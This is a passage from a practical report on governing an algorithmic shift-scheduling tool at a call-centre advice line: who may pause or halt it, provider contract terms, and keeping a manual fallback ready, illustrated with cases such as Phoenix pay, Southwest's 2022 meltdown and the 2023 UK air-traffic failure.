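The law leaves employers to decide how widely to share the authority to stop a tool. The argument for sharing it widely is that many faults start in one place. Suppose the scheduling tool has the wrong skill codes for one of the advice line's teams, and in a fortnight gives 30 of the team's 300 shifts to people who can't do the work. That is 10% of the team's shifts but only 1% of the line's. An analyst who reviews alerts weekly might not take it up until the following week, while the team manager would notice on reading the first draft schedule. If she has to persuade a director before the tool can be stopped, several more drafts may go out while she prepares her case.

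The argument for limiting who can halt the tool is that a manager may not know enough about other teams to judge correctly. She may see that her team is short on Monday without knowing that another team is covering for it. Managers will also disagree about what is intolerable, and some will simply dislike the tool. If only some teams stop using it, advisers doing the same job will have their Saturdays assigned by different rules.

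Needless halts also add up. Suppose each of the ten managers could halt the tool for the whole line, and each did so needlessly once every two years. There would be five needless halts a year. If each lasted 28 days, the time it takes to test a 14-day-ahead forecast, planners would spend 140 days a year doing the tool's work by hand. If each manager could halt the tool only for her own team, the manual work would fall to the equivalent of 14 days for the whole line. If her halt also lapsed after two working days unless the planning manager extended it, the total would fall to about one day.

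Toyota's car factories are the usual example of wide authority to stop work, but they also limit what one person can do. Any worker who notices a fault can pull a cord beside the line, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, so many pulls never stop it. The system depends on the team leader coming at once. The advice line needs a prompt response too, because a manager who pauses the tool and hears nothing for a week won't pause it again.

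Unlike a worker on a car line, who can see that a bolt is missing, call-centre staff can't see that a forecast is 10% low, because it looks like any other busy fortnight. Clinical trials have an extreme form of this problem and deal with it by giving authority to only a few people. While a drug trial is running, usually only an independent monitoring board and its statisticians can compare the treatment groups. The board checks the results against preset limits and recommends whether to continue.

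In 2002 the monitoring board of the Women's Health Initiative, an American study, recommended ending its trial of combined hormone treatment about three years early because breast cancers had crossed such a limit. The treatment was associated with roughly eight extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. A clinic with 200 women on the treatment would have seen one extra case about every six years, so no clinic might ever have raised the alarm.

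Monitoring boards have weaknesses too. Most can only advise the trial's sponsor or steering committee, which makes the decision. They also meet every few months, which is far too slow for a tool that publishes a schedule every day. They work largely because the sponsor agreed to the limits beforehand and would be embarrassed to ignore them.

The two examples deal with different kinds of failure, so they conflict less than they seem to. When a fault is visible in a single schedule, many people should be able to pause the tool, but only briefly and for a small group. When a failure shows up only in totals, whoever sees the totals should have the authority to halt the tool. At the advice line, that is the planning manager. Authority also has to match the parts of the software that can be halted separately. A team manager can put her own team's schedule into advisory mode, but the whole line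 shares one forecast, so she can't halt it for her team alone.

### Nights and the provider

The advice line takes no calls at night, but its software may still install an update or publish a schedule at two in the morning. The person awake then is likely to be an on-call software engineer who knows nothing about staffing. The engineer can safely hold back a schedule, because staff who expected it 14 days ahead lose only a few hours' notice, but shouldn't choose a replacement forecast or delete anything. A hospital whose matching tool assigns nurses overnight can't wait until morning to stop it, so every shift needs a person on site with full authority to switch to manual assignment.

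The contract can undermine all these arrangements. If changing the tool's mode requires a request to the provider's support desk, the planning manager can halt the tool only when the desk is open. If the price rises when the tool schedules fewer than 90% of shifts, every long halt increases the deployer's bill. A broad confidentiality clause could discourage the deployer from telling staff, or even a regulator, what went wrong. The deployer has the most influence over these terms before it signs.

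The provider should also have to tell its customers about the faults it knows of. A fault that appears at another customer on Monday could reach the advice line on Thursday, and a notice within 24 hours would give the planning manager two days to check her schedules.

### The advice line's assignment of authority

The advice line can put the whole arrangement on one page.

| Matter | Who, and on what terms |
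|---|---|
| Report a fault | Any adviser; the team manager replies the same day |
| Pause for one team, at once | The team manager puts her team's schedule into advisory mode and gives a reason; the pause ends after two working days unless the planning manager extends it |
| Halt for the whole line, at once | The planning manager on duty, without approval; she must halt the tool when a stop condition's trigger fires. If she is absent, the head of operations does it |
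| Challenge a decision not to halt | The staff representative gets written reasons within one working day and can appeal to a director who had no part in choosing the tool; the director can order a halt |
| Tell within an hour | Head of operations, all team managers, the software team and the provider |
| Tell the same day | Staff whose shifts may change, and their representative; also the authorities, where the law requires it |
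| Restart after a whole-line halt | The head of operations, once the planners have met the restart conditions; never the person who made the repair |
| Nights, and whenever no planner is on duty | The on-call engineer holds back new schedules and updates until a planner returns; he can't publish, delete or restart |
| Protection | Nobody loses pay, a bonus or a good appraisal over a halt made in good faith; the tool's budget pays for the extra work |
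| Provider: control | The line can change the tool's mode from its own accounts at any hour, for one team or for all |
| Provider: price | A halt brings no extra charge and no loss of discount |
| Provider: data | The line can export current schedules, leave and requests at any time; the provider keeps logs for at least six months |
| Provider: notice | Warning of serious faults at other customers within 24 hours, and of updates 14 days ahead, with the option to refuse them |
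| Provider: its own halts | Advance notice except in a security emergency; published schedules stay readable |
| Provider: confidentiality | No clause prevents the line from describing a fault to staff, their representatives or a regulator |

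## Keeping the manual process usable

The planning manager can now halt the scheduling tool at any hour, but someone still has to build the next schedule. The manual fallback works only if enough people are free to do the work, still know how, have current data and have recently done it against a deadline. Employers tend to lose this capacity without deciding to, because nobody has a reason to make schedules by hand while the tool works well.

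### The hours a halt adds

HCA said at a Palantir customer event in 2023 that making schedules had taken 10 to 20 hours a month and that its new scheduling process had cut this to one hour, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company made this claim before its dispute with nurses over Timpani. Becker's doesn't say whether the hours were for one manager, one ward or one hospital.

Suppose scheduling by hand takes 15 hours a month for each of the advice line's 10 teams, or 150 hours in total. With the tool, it takes 10 hours in total, so stopping the tool adds 140 hours of work a month.

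Spread over a month, 140 hours is slightly less than one full-time job. But planners can't build a month's schedule one day at a time, because they have to share weekends and days off fairly across the whole month. If the tool stops a week before the next month's schedule is due, the line needs four extra full-time planners that week, at 35 hours each. A business case based on the monthly average would show one post saved and leave out this peak.

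The forecasting and matching tools also save time, so suppose the line cuts four of its six planning posts to pay for all three tools. The two remaining planners would have 70 hours before the deadline to do 150 hours of work. Even if they did nothing else, they would finish after 15 days, eight days late. Staff would get six days' notice of their first shifts instead of 14. Freezing the last sound schedule would cover only a few of those days.

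Halting the forecasting tool is easier to manage because the planners already run the old spreadsheet forecast in the background for comparison. Keeping it ready as a fallback takes almost no extra work.

### Cutting the staff first

Canada's federal government made cuts like these before it knew whether its new pay system, Phoenix, would work. Phoenix was ordinary payroll software, launched in 2016. When it and the airline, air-traffic and timekeeping systems described below failed, people had to take over from software at short notice, although AI did not cause any of the failures.

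The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) reports that the government eliminated about 1,200 pay-adviser posts in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 550 posts at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. Of the new posts, 460 were for advisers. Many of the experienced advisers didn't move there. Advisers had previously handled an average of 184 employees' pay files each. The department in charge expected each adviser at the new centre to handle 200, and at least 400 once Phoenix was running.

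In July 2015, the Miramichi advisers were still using the old system and could handle only about 150 files each. The centre could handle about 69,000 files but already had 92,000. The executives running the project knew this but still sent it another 92,000.

The contingency plan for Phoenix was finished less than two weeks before the launch, and nobody tested it. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while people dealt with the problems. Before launching, the executives didn't consider the consultancy Gartner's advice to start with a few departments and run the old system alongside the new one. In 2022 Roch Huppé, then Canada's comptroller general, told a parliamentary committee that a key lesson came from the government's decision to turn the old system off instead of running both (openparliament.ca, 2022).

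The departments that used the Miramichi centre had 95,600 outstanding pay requests when Phoenix launched and 494,500 by June 2017, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports, and unresolved pay errors across the government came to more than C$520 million. The department responsible for Phoenix took four months to recognise that the problems were serious. The government rehired hundreds of pay experts, according to the Ottawa Business Journal's *Cost to fix Phoenix pay system to surpass $540 million*, but Global News reports that the backlog still stood at more than 233,000 transactions in September 2025. Statistics Canada had kept its old pay system for the temporary workers it hired for the 2016 census.

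The government couldn't simply stop using Phoenix, because it no longer had the old system or the people who knew how to run it. More advisers would not have prevented all of Phoenix's problems, since it went live without some critical functions, such as processing retroactive pay.

The drop from 184 files to 150 also gives a rough idea of how much slower inexperienced people are. At that rate the same work takes 23% longer, so the advice line's 150 hours of scheduling would become about 184 hours. Its two remaining planners would then finish about 11 days late, and staff would get roughly three days' notice.

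### Too many changes at once

A manual process that works in a normal week can fail when many schedules change at once, as Southwest Airlines found in December 2022. Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, told the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that a weather event had become a crew scheduling event within three days. A winter storm stopped most of Southwest's flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, the bases for a quarter of its flight crews. Crews usually work three-day assignments, so each cancelled flight could leave later flights without a crew.

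Southwest's crew scheduling software kept running, but last-minute cancellations came so quickly that schedulers couldn't keep the crew records up to date. Without current records, the software couldn't reassign crews.

Murray (2023), in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, testified for the pilots at the same hearing. As president of their union, he had a long-running dispute with management over this technology, but he too described changes overwhelming the schedulers, who resorted to assigning crews with pencil and paper. They also had to track crews by hand, which meant more phone calls, while crews spent hours on hold trying to reach them. Murray said Southwest had no extra schedulers on reserve when the storm arrived, although a smaller failure in October 2021 had already led to more than 2,200 cancelled flights.

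Southwest recovered by reducing its schedulers' workload. It cut its flights by two-thirds for three days, moved crews and aircraft back into position, and then returned to a full schedule. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023), the airline had by then cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers. The department imposed a $140 million penalty for poor customer care, including late refunds and unanswered phones, rather than for the scheduling itself.

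Afterwards Southwest set up a group of extra staff who could join the crew schedulers at the first sign of a backlog, and improved a dashboard that sends alerts at preset thresholds. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) waives the last $11 million of the penalty in return for the airline's $112.4 million investment in its operations centre, including software to help crews and aircraft recover from disruption.

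The advice line changes about 90 published shifts a fortnight, or six a day. If each change takes ten minutes by hand, that is an hour's work a day. A flu outbreak might bring 60 changes a day, or ten hours of work, while the same planners are building next month's schedule.

### Seven terminals for a country's flights

Britain's air-traffic failure of 28 August 2023 shows how far manual capacity can fall below that of software. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris, which included a waypoint in North Dakota with the same three-letter code as one in France. The software calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

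A backup system took over, but it ran the same software, received the same flight plan and also shut down. Both systems failed within about 20 seconds. A second copy of a tool can protect an employer against a broken server, but not against a fault in the tool itself.

Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handled 800 in a busy hour. The main control centre had only seven terminals for manual entry, because staff normally used them just to correct the few plans that the software rejected. The second centre, at Prestwick, also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter complete plans.

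The staff spent their limited time updating the records of aircraft already in the air, and the authorities restricted departures. Reviewers found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure, but it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

The advice line should also decide in advance which work comes first during a halt. Shifts in the next few days matter more than shifts three weeks away, and phone cover matters more than cover for letters.

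### Working without the data

People also need the data the tool holds. In December 2021 a ransomware attack shut down cloud services run by UKG, whose Kronos software recorded working hours for many large employers, including hospitals. Some of the affected products also built schedules. Employers had to manage without the software, as they would after a deliberate stop, and UKG took about six weeks to restore the core services.

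Some employers collected hours on paper or in spreadsheets. Others repeated an earlier pay packet and promised to correct it later. This worked for staff with regular hours, but people who had worked overtime or extra shifts over Christmas could be underpaid for weeks, and some sued their employers.

To avoid this, the advice line needs a nightly export that the planners can open without the tool. It should contain:

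- published shifts and changes to them;
- contracted hours, availability and approved leave;
- qualifications and experience, with an explanation of each code;
- agreed adjustments, such as no night shifts for health reasons;
- phone numbers, and call counts for the past year.

If staff make 600 requests a fortnight, a week-old export would be missing about 300 of them, and an export from last night would be missing about 40. The file contains sensitive personal information, so only the people on the fallback rota should be able to open it. They should open it every month, because an automatic export can produce empty files for months before anyone notices.

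### Which skills fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why it is risky to rely on people who no longer do the work. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to an operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. The operator gets little practice but may need more skill than someone who does the work every day, because failures tend to happen in unusual conditions.

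She also has to catch up on the current situation, which people normally know from doing the work. At the advice line, a planner who hasn't built a schedule for months won't know who has just swapped weekends or which new advisers still need an experienced colleague beside them.

Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated systems depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later operators would not have that experience. So the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to take over.

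Experiments with pilots suggest that some skills last better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' handling of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising when an instrument had failed. Performance on these mental tasks was related to how often the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was on.

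The best-known recent study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors there still did some examinations without the AI, and the study compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

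Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without its help. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from under two to over ten percentage points.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed. Critics noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may miss more. The detection rate in the later period was only about 25% even with the AI. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI should have brought the rate back to at least its old level, unless it helped only a little. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they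 could have become less attentive.

None of these people were scheduling shifts. A planner has hours or days to find a mistake, can look up the rest rules, and can run a program to check for breaches, whereas a pilot or a doctor may have only seconds. The study of pilots is probably the better guide because building a schedule, like flying, requires keeping track of many things, choosing the next step and noticing bad data. It suggests that planners could still use the spreadsheet but might not notice that the schedule leaves the same team short every Monday.

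Staff turnover may erode manual scheduling skills more than forgetting does. If a fifth of the planners leave and are replaced each year, after three years only about half the team will have worked there before the tool arrived, and after five years only about a third. The others may never have built a schedule by hand.

### A schedule that two planners can build

The planners don't need to produce by hand everything the tool produces. Southwest reduced its problem by cancelling flights. The advice line can't cancel calls, but it can use a simpler schedule for a few weeks.

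The simple schedule keeps the legal rest periods, contracted hours, approved leave, agreed adjustments and the minimum number of people on the phones. It also puts at least one experienced adviser on every shift. It drops shift requests and the search for the cheapest combination. Each team works a fixed rotation. A typical half-hour has 27 people on the phones instead of 25, so that small mistakes don't leave callers waiting. The two extra people add about 25 rostered hours a day, by the earlier calculation.

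Suppose this reduces the work from 15 hours a team to five, though five is a guess that hasn't been tested. The work for ten teams would then take 50 hours, or about 61 if the planners are 23% slower than they were. The two planners who could not build the full schedule in a week could build this one, with a few hours to spare for urgent changes.

Staff would lose some control over their shifts, so the line should agree the rotation with their representatives before launch and limit how long it can last, perhaps to four weeks. By then the planners should be able to take requests again, even if the tool is still off.

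### Practice and drills

The planners can stay in practice if they keep making some schedules by hand. At the advice line, they could do this for one team each month, rotating the teams so that none is permanently under different rules. An experienced planner should work with someone who has never made a schedule by hand. The advice line can also compare these schedules with the tool's drafts, which gives it a more recent baseline than figures from before the launch.

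Building one team's schedule by hand in an ordinary month does little to prepare staff for building all ten in a hurry. After Southwest's failure, Murray asked Congress to press the airline for full-scale simulations and exercises. The advice line could hold a drill every quarter with the two planners and two team managers.

| Part of the drill | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Work and time | Four weeks of simple schedules for all ten teams, finished within two working days |
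| Data | Nothing but the latest export; nobody opens the tool |
| Law and contracts | No rest-rule breaches, and nobody working during approved leave |
| Cover | Every half-hour at or above the minimum, with an experienced adviser on every shift |
| Interruptions | 20 invented absences arrive on the second day, and the planners cover all of them |
| Outside help | The team reaches an engineer at the provider within an hour |
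| People | The most experienced planner is absent from every second drill, and a third team manager takes her place |

The row on outside help is based on the air-traffic failure. The operator's engineers waited more than four hours before asking the software's manufacturer for help, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. The drill excludes the best planner because a halt may come while she is on holiday, and a drill that depends on her would not show whether the other staff can plan without her.

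Nobody publishes the drill's schedules. A program separate from the tool should check them, since the tool could have the same coding mistake as the schedules.

If the team fails, the stop condition applies to expansion. The tool can't take on more teams or move from advisory to enforced mode, and the line can't cut any more planning posts, until the team passes a second attempt, due within 30 days. The tool itself should keep running, because halting it would hand all the work to people who have just shown that they can't do it. After a second failure, two or three teams should go back to manual schedules for a few months to give the planners the practice they lack.

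Passing one drill is weak evidence that a team can still run the manual process. A team with an even chance of failing each drill would still pass four in a row one time in 16. The line could move to two drills a year after four passes in a row, and return to four a year whenever a planner leaves.

### Whether the fallback consumes the savings

Drills use planners' time, which the line bought the tool to save. A finance director would be right to object if the fallback meant keeping four planners on standby all year. At £25 an hour, they would cost about £182,000, more than four times what the scheduling tool saves.

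NERL, the company whose flight-planning system failed in 2023, estimated that matching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff in the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. Even if those staff prevented the failure's entire cost of £75 million to £100 million, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NERL also warned that so much manual entry would cause dangerous errors. The independent panel agreed that this much manual capacity was not justified, but told NERL to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving.

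The advice line's fallback is one of these cheaper arrangements, because the people who run it spend most of the year on other work.

| Each year | Hours | At £25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One team's schedule by hand each month | 168 | £4,200 |
| Four drills, each with four people for two days | 224 | £5,600 |
| Checking exports and updating instructions | 48 | £1,200 |
| Total for the fallback | 440 | £11,000 |
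| Saved by the scheduling tool, before the fallback | 1,680 | £42,000 |

The fallback takes up about a quarter of the savings, leaving £31,000 a year towards the tool's price.

Suppose a halt comes a week before the next schedule is due and lasts 28 days. Without a fallback, two inexperienced planners publish the schedule 11 days late, and staff get less notice than promised for about 2,360 shifts. If the line values each short-notice shift at the extra hour's pay Oregon sets for late additions, and advisers earn £15 an hour, the halt costs about £35,000. With a fallback, staff get their full notice, but the two extra people on the phones cost £10,500 over the 28 days.

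| Average yearly cost | Without a fallback | With a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One halt every two years | £17,500 | £16,250 |
| One halt every five years | £7,000 | £13,100 |

On these figures, the fallback barely covers its cost if the tool is halted once every two years, and loses about £6,100 a year if halts are rarer. A provider could fairly use that second row to argue that staff need less rehearsal of the manual process when the tool is reliable.

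The table assumes that the planning manager halts the tool equally promptly in both cases. But a manager who knows that her planners can't build a schedule has a strong reason to wait another fortnight. If the failing tool leaves the phones as short-staffed as the bad forecast did earlier, about 5,200 more callers would wait too long in that time. With a halt every five years, the fallback has to be worth another £30,500 each time to break even. Preventing the fortnight's delay would cover that if sparing each of those callers the wait is worth about £6 to the line.
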